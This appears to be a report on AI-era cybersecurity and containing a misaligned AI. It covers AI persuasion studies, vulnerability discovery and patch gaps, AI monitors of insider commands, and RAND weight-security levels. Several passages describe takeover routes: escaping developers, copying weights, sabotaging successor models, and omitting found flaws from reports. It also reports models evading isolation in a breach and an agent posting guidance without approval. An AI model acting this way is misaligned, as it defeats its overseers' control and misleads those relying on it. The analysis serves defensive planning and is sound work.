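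Newer and larger experiments give more cause for concern. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

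Changing someone's opinion about taxes is very different from persuading them to help an intruder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions that persuasion worked best in long, detailed conversations, which people may not choose to have outside an experiment.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what people would do for an AI. Twenty-two volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46 per cent) did so for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

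The study is small, and the two partners recommended different apps, one of which may have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so real con artists might have done better. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that an AI's advantage over paid human persuaders faded over repeated interactions, so it is unclear whether longer contact generally helps an AI or makes people warier.

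Insiders who knowingly misuse their access account for only 3 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, but they can do a lot of damage because they pass every identity check. In April 2026 a US court sentenced two former incident responders, people whom companies call in after a break-in, to four years in prison each for ransomware attacks on American companies. jcmunera notes that one had managed a response team and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims. No AI recruited them, and nobody seems to have measured whether one could recruit people like them.

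### Could AI make these defences easier?

Security experts have long recommended two measures that still help after an attacker has deceived an employee. Least privilege limits what that employee can give away, and two-person approval means the attacker has to deceive a second person too. Both slow everyday work, which is a large part of why organisations apply them inconsistently.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argued in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024) that capable AI could remove much of this burden. He concentrates on insiders because most outside attackers begin by impersonating one. He argues that cheap AI labour would make strict policies practical where people alone could not keep up with them. This argument doesn't depend on AI fixing software.

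Under his proposal, an AI would read every command that an employee entered before the computer ran it, whereas a human approver could examine only a small fraction of them. The AI would block the most suspicious commands and alert a colleague, and it would flag doubtful ones for later review. AI could also investigate far more automatic alerts than a security team has time for.

Permissions are another example. SELinux, a set of tools for Linux, can restrict in detail what each program may do, but Shlegeris says hardly anyone outside the military uses it because it is annoying to configure. A single script might need a hundred lines of rules, and someone has to run it repeatedly to find out which permissions are missing. An AI could do that quickly, which would make it practical to limit many more programs to the permissions they need.

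Shlegeris goes further and suggests taking some powers away from employees altogether. They would tell an administrator AI in plain English what they needed, and it would write the commands. An insider would then find it harder to hide something harmful in a cleverly written command. However, the AI would gain the powers that the employees lost, which would be a worse arrangement if the AI were misaligned. Shlegeris assumes that the guarding AI is trustworthy, but adds that the same methods could let trusted models watch over less trusted ones.

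A trustworthy AI can still be tricked. Shlegeris replies that an insider has few chances to practise, because a failed attempt could get them caught. If a trick works one time in 100, an insider who can try it only once has a 1 per cent chance of success, but an escaped AI that tried it once at each of 100 companies would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The method therefore works better for an AI developer guarding its own systems than for the world at large.

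Shlegeris is "very unsure" that these measures would radically reduce security risk overall, but thinks they could drastically reduce the risk of insiders stealing large amounts of data. His main premise looks stronger now because AI has become much more capable since 2024, but the assumption that people can tell which models to trust looks no stronger.

### Which routes can engineering close?

Misconfiguration and stolen passwords look the easiest to fix. Secure defaults, sign-in keys and constant checking by AI could remove most of the easy openings at any organisation that adopted them. An escaped AI could still target organisations that had not adopted them.

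Engineering can limit an attacker's access through a supplier but can't eliminate it, because the supplier needs some access to do its work. For example, a company can stop its payroll firm from reading its research files, but the firm still needs to see the payroll data.

Deception and recruitment are the hardest to deal with, because an organisation can't function unless it allows somebody to do dangerous things. The parcel-locker company described at the start could close its helpline and send codes only to registered phones. But residents lose their phones, so an employee must be able to register a new one, and a caller could deceive that employee. The company could require residents to come in person with identification, which would stop most strangers but inconvenience residents.

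It could also require a second employee to approve each change. If a caller could deceive one employee in ten, and the two employees judged the request independently, the chance of deceiving both would be one in 100. If the second employee usually approved whatever the first had approved, the chance would stay close to one in ten. An AI reviewer might be more diligent, but somebody must be able to overrule it when it wrongly refuses a resident, and that person could be deceived too.

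Approval rules offer the least protection against orders from people at the top of an organization. A system can check who gave an order and how many people agreed to it, but not whether they had good reasons. If an AI persuades a chief executive or a minister to give an order within their powers, the order will pass every security check.

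## Can flaws be found and fixed faster than attackers use them?

AI has made flaws much quicker to find, and the best-staffed software makers now fix them much faster. But most organisations have become slower to install the fixes. Attackers can keep using a flaw until somebody finds it, developers fix it, and the owner of each machine installs the fix, so speeding up one step may only leave more flaws waiting at the next. Rewriting code in a memory-safe language removes the need to find and fix memory errors, but most old code will still be running for years.

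### Are the flaws running out?

In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed. Mozilla thinks this advantage will shrink because it has found no type of flaw that people can find and the model can't. It also doubts that future models will discover types of flaw beyond human understanding, since people designed Firefox in separate parts that they could reason about.

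A month later, the same model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a file-transfer program built into phones, cars, televisions and servers. Curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) on lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing.

Several differences help explain the gap. Curl has only 176,000 lines of code, far fewer than a browser. Other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier flaws were already fixed. Curl was also scanned only once, while Mozilla built a system that ran many searches at once, each aimed at a particular file.

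The two projects also count flaws differently. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity if it causes certain kinds of crash, usually without checking whether anyone could exploit it. Mozilla gave 180 of the 271 flaws that rating. Curl's team rejects reports about behaviour that its documentation already warns of.

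Curl still had many flaws after the Mythos scan. Its next release, in June, fixed a record 18, according to AISLE (2026), a company that uses AI to search for flaws and found the oldest one ever reported in curl. The release after that fixed nine, and Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more for October, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in the nearly 30 years before the scan, and it added 49 in the five months after.

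Security researchers were debating how many flaws software contains long before AI could search for them. In a 2014 speech, the security expert Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one serious flaw makes a program noticeably safer if it has only 20, but hardly any safer if it has 20,000.

One way to tell is to see how often separate searchers find the same flaws. If one team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, a rough estimate of the total is:

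total ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *c*

Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in the same program. If 50 of those flaws are the same, the program probably has about 200 in total. If only five are the same, it probably has about 2,000.

In a 2017 study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders would discover only 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year, and that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. Such a low rate of rediscovery suggests that flaws were dense, though people who stockpile exploits may prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. In another study that year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of reported bugs and estimated a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent a year.

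Fixing a flaw harms an attacker only if the attacker has found it or would have, so it matters how often different people find the same flaw. AI is probably making this more common, since many people now run similar models on the same code. Mozilla has seen more duplicate reports from outside researchers, and it now gives its own automated tools seven days to find a new flaw before it will pay an outsider for reporting it.

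More duplicates could mean that few flaws are left, or that similar tools search similar places. In either case, defenders are removing the flaws that an attacker with the same tools would find. Duplicates are much less reassuring about a more capable AI, which might find flaws that none of the defenders' tools can.

In an April 2026 post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg proposed another test. If tools had found nearly all the old flaws, the newly discovered ones would mostly be recent mistakes, and their average age would fall towards zero. In curl, the average age had not started to fall, and he concluded, "We are not close." He acknowledged that one project is weak evidence. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study of the OpenBSD operating system by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, found that flaws in the original code became rarer over the years, but people took more than two and a half years to report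 even half of those known by the end of the study.

Serious flaws may run out sooner than minor ones. In November, an Anthropic service scanned curl and reported 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last was so wrong that following the AI's advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But the high-severity flaw had turned up only weeks earlier, after about a year of intensive AI searches. Google also expects attackers' AI to combine minor flaws into serious attacks.

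Defenders can probably find nearly all the serious flaws that today's models could find in a small, heavily searched program like curl. But they can't confirm that they have found them all, because nothing can check that a search is complete the way a proof checker can check a proof, so a misaligned model doing the search could leave flaws out of its report without anyone knowing.

### Who repairs them?

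Large software makers have greatly increased the number of flaws they fix. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Over 100 people contributed code, and many worked long days. Microsoft fixed 570 flaws in July. A mid-April Chrome update fixed 16 flaws that Google had found itself, and a 5 May update fixed 100, according to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*.

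AI can write some of the repairs. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched open-source software for planted flaws without human help. They found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and produced 11 repairs for real flaws. The contest's organisers could prepare tests for each planted flaw, whereas a maintainer often has to work out what the right behaviour is. Some of the repairs that came with Anthropic's November reports were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to analyse the problem and write the fix.

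Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, but there is no good public count of the repairs that followed. Garrity could match few of the programme's findings to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The others may still have been fixed, because one entry can cover many bugs. Mozilla put 316 bugs, including the 271 from Mythos Preview, under three entries. Other findings may have been duplicates or mistakes, or may not have been reviewed yet.

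Small projects have much less capacity. Even curl, which is better off than most because Stenberg works on it full time, has struggled. By May it was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could recover. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026), a weekly email, reports that curl then received about ten a day for several days running in October. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used open-source projects, described similar floods of useful reports.

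Better reports make the problem harder, because maintainers can't dismiss real flaws as they could the nonsense that AI tools used to produce. They must confirm each flaw, judge how serious it is, write and test a fix, find out which versions it affects and warn users. A hasty fix can also introduce a new flaw or miss a similar one nearby. Outside researchers use AI to look for these mistakes as soon as curl publishes its fixes.

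Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so more people can help fix them. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that attackers can read the reports too, which gives them slightly longer to use each flaw, but he saw no way to avoid this. For projects with too few maintainers, faster discovery can therefore make users less safe for a while. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* warns that finding flaws faster improves security only if people can also check and repair them faster.

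### How long do machines stay exposed?

A fix protects a machine only once its owner installs it, and the delay between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. In 2025, the more than 13,000 organisations covered by Verizon's 2026 report fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days.

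The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed completely, since the median for all flaws could not be 43 days if three-quarters of them were still open somewhere. "Fully fixed" is a strict standard because a single forgotten server is enough to fail it, but that server may be all an intruder needs.

Organisations may be working just as hard, but the median one had roughly 50 per cent more of these vulnerabilities to deal with than the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Even the best organisations fix at most 30 to 40 per cent within the first week, and Passwork, which sells password software, says this ceiling has barely moved in three years.

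Attackers can now exploit flaws on a large scale within days of their publication. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, before a fix existed. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers using AI had working exploits. Four days after publication, a campaign that probably also relied on AI hit hundreds of organisations (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

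Google described a more automated case in November. Attackers had run an AI system that turned newly released patches into working exploits with no person involved. Investigators found stolen data on the same server as the AI system. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind. Google thinks exploiting flaws that already have a fix may be more efficient for attackers than searching for unknown ones.

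These times give a simple estimate of how long a machine is exposed:

days exposed = days until the fix is installed − days until attackers have an exploit

If the result is negative, the owner installed the fix in time and the exposure is zero.

| Time to install the fix | Exposure if an exploit exists after 1 day | Exposure if an exploit exists after 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days (latest median) | 42 days | 39 days |
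| 32 days (previous median) | 31 days | 28 days |
| 7 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 1 day | none | none |

The typical organisation also had 50% more flaws to fix. If attackers had an exploit after one day in both years, its total exposure, measured as flaws multiplied by days, roughly doubled (1.5 × 42 ÷ 31 ≈ 2.0).

This case is worse than is typical. Attackers use few published vulnerabilities, and usually not this soon. VulnCheck's median time from publication to evidence of exploitation is 80 days, which would have given an organisation that took 43 days enough time to install the fix. The calculation also leaves out flaws that organisations never finished fixing, and any attacks before a fix existed, as with PaperCut.

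Slowing attackers down again seems unrealistic, because anyone with a capable model can study a public fix. Cutting the installation time from 43 days to one would remove nearly all of the exposure in the table, even if attackers always needed a day or less.

### What may never be patched

Some devices can't realistically receive a fix. In November 2026, the security firm Forescout used AI to search ten popular TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Many devices in critical infrastructure contain such software. The researchers found 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours and estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without AI (Geller 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*).

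Once the stack is fixed, the maker of each device has to build the corrected version into an update, and the owner may have to shut down a pump or a hospital monitor to install it. If the maker has gone out of business or no longer supports the product, the device won't get the fix. The fixes for all 99 flaws have to go through these steps, though the study measured only how quickly AI could find flaws, not how many devices will stay vulnerable.

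A fix can fail to reach even an ordinary computer. Stenberg describes a large US power company that found an outdated copy of curl on its Windows machines and asked the curl project to update it. The project couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Thousands of Windows programs include curl, so the company first had to find out which one had installed it.

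A device that nobody can patch stays exposed until its owner replaces it. If industrial equipment stays in use for 20 years and a flaw becomes public at a random point in that time, the equipment will be exposed for ten years on average. That is about 3,650 days, nearly 90 times the 42 days in the worst row of the table.

Owners can still limit the danger by keeping such devices off the internet or by allowing connections only through a well-maintained machine. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) recommends extra protections of this kind for medical and industrial equipment that owners cannot patch. These protections help only if the owner knows that the device exists and what it is connected to. They also leave the old flaws in place for any intruder who gets past the outer machine.

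### Can the patch gap be closed?

Automatic updates are the most direct way to get fixes installed quickly, because nobody has to remember to install anything. Browsers and phones already use them, and deSouza recommends them for systems that face the internet. Many companies hold back because an update can break something. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A software maker can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small share of machines first and stopping if they fail.

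An attacker who takes over an update system can also send malicious software to every machine that trusts it. deSouza notes that installing new versions immediately conflicts with keeping older ones that people have learned to trust. Faster updates would fix many small vulnerabilities, but they would make a few software makers' update systems much more valuable to an AI seeking power, so those systems would need far better protection than the machines they serve.

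More frequent releases shorten an earlier delay, the time between finishing a fix and releasing it. The code behind Chrome is public, so attackers may see a fix before users receive it. In 2023 Google began releasing Chrome's security updates every week instead of every two weeks. If developers finish fixes at random times, that cuts the average wait from seven days to three and a half. The change makes little difference to a company that takes 43 days to install the update, and users still have to restart the browser.

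Temporary shields are meant to protect machines while their owners test the real fix. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI and the network company Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool for Linux. An AI agent writes each shield, a small program that blocks the behaviour an exploit depends on, and checks that ordinary requests still work. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026), the tool can switch on a shield without stopping the service once a person has approved it, and the shield is removed when the real fix arrives. In a controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's Codex blocked Java4Shell.

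The design suits flaws like the PaperCut ones, where each day of delay matters, but one controlled experiment is weak evidence of how well shields hold up against an attacker who looks for a way around them. The tool runs inside the core of the operating system, so a mistake there could be serious. People have to approve each shield, and they may stop reading carefully if hundreds arrive in a month. Shirudo can't help devices that don't run Linux or that nobody maintains, and an organisation that is slow to install fixes may be slow to install Shirudo too.

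Early access gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same model. The Firefox repairs show how much a well-prepared team can do with it. But defenders do not always get access in time. Stenberg was offered Mythos Preview for curl and signed a contract, then waited for weeks until somebody else offered to run the scan for him. A head start of a few months also covers only discovery and repair, so some owners will not have installed the fixes by the time attackers catch up.

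Giving defenders early access to new models offers less protection against a misaligned AI than against criminals. Criminals have to wait until a model, or one like it, becomes available to them, but a misaligned model has its abilities as soon as its developer trains it. If defenders have searched the world's software only with older models, the new one may find flaws they missed. A developer could reduce this problem by having each new model search important software under close supervision before giving it wider access, provided the model reports what it finds.

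### Is the transition more dangerous than the end state?

Flaws in maintained software can probably be found and fixed faster than criminals use them. deSouza expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition "a critical window of risk". Mozilla similarly says that the present situation can feel terrifying but is good news in the long run.

Suppose a company always installs Firefox updates 43 days late. The number of published fixes it is missing at any time is:

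missing fixes = fixes released per day × days of delay

At the 2025 rate of about 25 fixes a month, the company would be missing about 36 fixes. At April's rate of 423 a month, it would be missing about 600, or only about 14 if it installed updates after one day. The flaws existed before the fixes did, but each fix gives attackers a clue to where a flaw was. As the flaws run out, the number of fixes should fall again, and a slow company's exposure will fall with it.

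For AI takeover, the transition looks somewhat less dangerous. A highly capable AI could find many of the flaws by itself, so it would learn little from published fixes, while every installed fix would remove an opening it might have used. Delaying discovery to protect organisations that are slow to install fixes would therefore make more sense against criminals than against such an AI. The danger is that a misaligned AI might appear before the fixes have reached most machines.

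Defenders may also never finish, because each more capable model could find flaws that earlier ones missed and start another rush of repairs. Later rushes should involve fewer repairs to old code if defenders keep up, but people and AI are also writing new code. Mozilla warns that code written with AI could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws might appear as fast as anyone could find them.

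Browsers, phones and well-run servers will probably be in the most danger over the next two or three years, although that depends on how quickly models improve and how many owners switch to automatic updates. Industrial equipment will stay vulnerable for much longer. A controller installed in 2026 that can't receive updates could still be running with the same flaws in 2046.

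## Which systems should be secured first, and who would pay?

AI developers' own data centres should probably come first, followed by the large cloud and identity providers. An AI that took over any of these would gain far more than it would from an ordinary company, and there are few enough of them to secure thoroughly. There are too many power and water companies for that, so it makes more sense to limit the harm an intruder could do there. Owners are unlikely to pay for all of this, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

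### What a break-in would give an AI

The table compares four groups of systems. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| System | What an AI could gain | How concentrated it is | How replaceable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' data centres and model weights | Freedom from its developer, computing power, influence over later models | A handful of companies | Nobody can recall a copied model |
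| Cloud and identity providers | Computing power and access to thousands of organisations | Three companies sell over half of the world's cloud computing | Customers may need months or years to move |
| Power, water and communications | A way to threaten people or disrupt their response | Tens of thousands of operators, many with the same equipment | Backups often last only hours or days |
| Military and biological facilities | Weapons or dangerous organisms | Few sites hold the most dangerous ones | The harm could be irreversible |

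AI developers should be secured first, partly because a misaligned AI would start out on their machines. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Besides escaping, a misaligned AI in that position might sabotage or manipulate the developer's models to influence its successors. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists both sabotage and manipulation of its models as dangers, alongside theft.

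Cloud providers come next because any escaped AI, whoever built it, needs computers to run on. Identity providers, which check logins for other organisations, matter because one break-in can give an attacker access to many of them.

A further problem is that identity systems can check that an AI agent has a valid pass, but can't tell whether it is doing what the person who sent it wanted. Nguyen notes in *Scaling Intelligence* that programs and other nonhuman users now greatly outnumber people on these systems. In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect guidance on an internal forum without its operator's approval. An employee followed it and exposed sensitive data for nearly two hours. Narrower, shorter-lived passes for agents would limit both such mistakes and what a misaligned agent could do.

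Large providers also need a way to recover when their own network is down. In October 2021, one mistaken command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff could not get into the affected systems, even in person, and that the outage lasted six hours.

Utilities are much harder to secure one by one than AI developers are. The US alone has about 50,000 community water systems. A budget of $100 million would provide $20 million for each of five AI developers, but only $2,000 for each water system. But many utilities use the same products, and Forscey and colleagues describe how identical copies of a component can all fail at once. Defenders could therefore start with the makers of the most common control equipment.

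They could also start with the utilities whose failure would do the most harm. The US government already identifies "Section 9" companies, where a cyber incident could reasonably cause a regional or national catastrophe. *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) proposes formally verifying these companies' software, starting with memory-safe languages where verification is too expensive.

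Military systems and laboratories that hold dangerous organisms could do the most harm in a single incident, but they rank below AI developers here because governments already guard many of them closely and keep some of their systems off the internet. Extra money may also buy less. The US Department of Defense is well funded, but its target for office systems is to adopt "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking even users who are already inside, by 2027. For systems that run physical equipment, Kramer and colleagues report an initial target of 2030 for some and several years later for others. A simpler safeguard is to ensure that no computer command can release weapons or dangerous organisms unless people on site also act.

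### How secure are AI developers?

The usual yardstick comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed security and AI experts about how attackers might steal model weights. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
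| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, including software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A developer that rewrote all its software in Rust could still be at SL1 if it kept a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine.

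The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Its sources were two unnamed people, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days, and that no leading developer met that standard.

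SL3 is probably too low for containing a capable misaligned AI. Such an AI would have an insider's access, and the Astra models' success in AISI's Zero Energy test suggests that it could also have the skills of a strong hacking team. RAND designed the scale to rate defenses against human thieves, so even a high level would not guarantee containment.

### Building SL5

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 the task force published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, which concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The draft assumes an attacker with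 the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Under the draft, the developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "enclaves" that run only tested and approved code. AI models could run research experiments, but in confined areas outside the enclaves.

Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. The time needed to copy a model out is:

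time = size of the weights ÷ maximum outgoing rate

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. Copying them takes 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but 231 days if outgoing data is limited to 100 kilobytes per second. That limit still allows roughly 17,000 words of text to leave every second. If the AI could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take 58 days, which still gives staff plenty of time to notice. These rates are hypothetical. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

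Limiting how much data can leave a system protects large files much better than it protects ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of the know-how behind AI systems can leak in a brief conversation.

The isolation would be very inconvenient for developers. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites. A model that serves customers online also can't be fully isolated. The draft is mainly meant for a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, when the model's main value may come from work inside the company.

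Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. Their draft has no measures specifically for misaligned AI, though its defences against states would provide much of the same protection. *Securing AI from exfiltration* mentions another project, the Intelligence Security Lab, which is developing highly secure computing clusters.

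Measures for misaligned AI are lacking, and adding them looks like the first priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects. Working out how an AI might attack the infrastructure it runs on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, so RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias.

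### Designing for limited damage

Engineers can protect power and water systems by assuming that an intruder will sometimes get in and limiting the damage that follows. Steffenson argues for this approach in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, writing on behalf of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government lab that has worked on it for more than a decade. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, find out exactly how the equipment delivers them, and redesign it so that no computer can cause the worst failures.

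If software controls a hospital's boiler, engineers can fit a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software does. An intruder might still turn the heating off, but could not make the boiler burst by raising the pressure. If staff can also run the boiler by hand, the hospital may be cold for an hour instead of a week. These protections work whether the intruder used a memory error, a stolen password or a flaw that nobody else had discovered.

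Manual operation has worked in a real attack. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and operating the switches by hand.

Restoring power would be harder if many power companies were attacked at once. Suppose a company has 60 substations to restore and ten crews, half of them borrowed from neighbouring companies. If each substation takes a crew two hours, the ten crews can restore them all in 12 hours. If the neighbours are also under attack and can't lend their crews, the work takes 24 hours. The crews must also be able to disconnect the remote controls, or the intruder could switch everything off again.

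Steffenson says the approach is becoming more competitive because the cost of constant monitoring and repair keeps rising, while a company pays for a redesign once. The essay gives no figures, and a redesign has running costs too, because companies would have to keep enough staff who can run the equipment by hand and let them practise. Companies that automate their equipment often cut these staff. The approach also suits machinery much better than information, since a physical safeguard such as a pressure valve can limit damage to equipment but can't reverse the theft of a secret.

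### Why owners spend too little

The owner of a system pays for its security but bears only part of the cost of a break-in. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost it $10 million and everyone else $90 million. Preventing the attack would save the company an average of $1 million a year and society as a whole $10 million. If prevention costs $2 million a year, the company loses money by paying for it, although the total benefit is five times the cost.

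The costs of real attacks have spread in this way. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, exploited a flaw in Ukrainian tax software and spread to international companies, causing an estimated $10 billion in damage. The maker of the tax software could have paid for only a tiny part of that. Steffenson adds that connecting equipment to a network saves money immediately, while the value of resilience is almost impossible to measure until something goes wrong.

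Open-source maintainers often have no income from their software. Volunteers had to fix Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java library used in millions of devices, perhaps billions. Their first fix took two weeks, and attacks had begun by then. Any company that used the library could have paid them to check it earlier, but each could also wait for somebody else to do so. Paying 1,000 maintainers $200,000 a year each would cost $200 million a year, a fiftieth of the damage NotPetya caused.

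AI developers face a similar problem. Gekker and colleagues want public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. A developer that adopted SL5 alone would also slow its own research but not its rivals'. Requiring SL5 of every developer would remove most of that disadvantage.

### What the law requires so far

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is the most demanding general law on the security of software products. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

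The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act should help with insecure settings and slow fixes, but it does not require memory-safe languages. The main duties don't apply to products on the market before the 2027 date unless the maker substantially changes them, so many of today's unpatchable devices will stay in use. The Act exempts volunteers who publish software without selling it, but it doesn't pay for their work. It also exempts products made solely for defence.

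The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. It doesn't specify a RAND security level, so a company could argue that SL3 is adequate.

The US has relied more on advice. CISA and the FBI asked makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish a roadmap by 1 January 2026 explaining how they would remove memory errors from their most important code, such as network-facing code. The deadline was not legally binding, but a published plan lets customers compare suppliers and complain when one falls behind.

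Liability would give companies a stronger reason to act. A revised EU directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making US software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress passed no such law before Biden left office. Kramer and colleagues suggest protecting companies from some liability instead, to encourage them to cooperate with the government.

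Compensation claims are a poor way to prevent a takeover. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, however much harm its product does, and the courts might not be working after a takeover. Rules that apply before an accident, such as a required security level for training the most capable models, avoid both problems. OpenAI has asked governments to require AI developers, and the companies that host and deploy their models, to secure the systems they control.

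### Who should pay?

AI developers can afford most of their own security, which protects the public from a risk the developers create. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that they could do much more and should be required to. Governments would still need to provide what companies can't buy, such as secret intelligence about attackers and thorough vetting of staff. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the security of these companies is a national responsibility and shouldn't be left to business decisions.

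Cloud providers can spread the cost over millions of customers. Shared open-source code has no customers to charge, so it needs public money or contributions from the companies that use it. The Great Refactor's $100 million would be a one-off cost, but the code would need maintenance for as long as people use it.

For utilities, Kramer and colleagues propose direct funding or tax credits that would also cover upgrades and maintenance, starting with the Section 9 companies. Small utilities need the help most. If a safer control system costs $500,000, that is $1 per household in a city with 500,000 households, but $500 per household in a town with 1,000.

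## Would secure software stop a takeover attempt?

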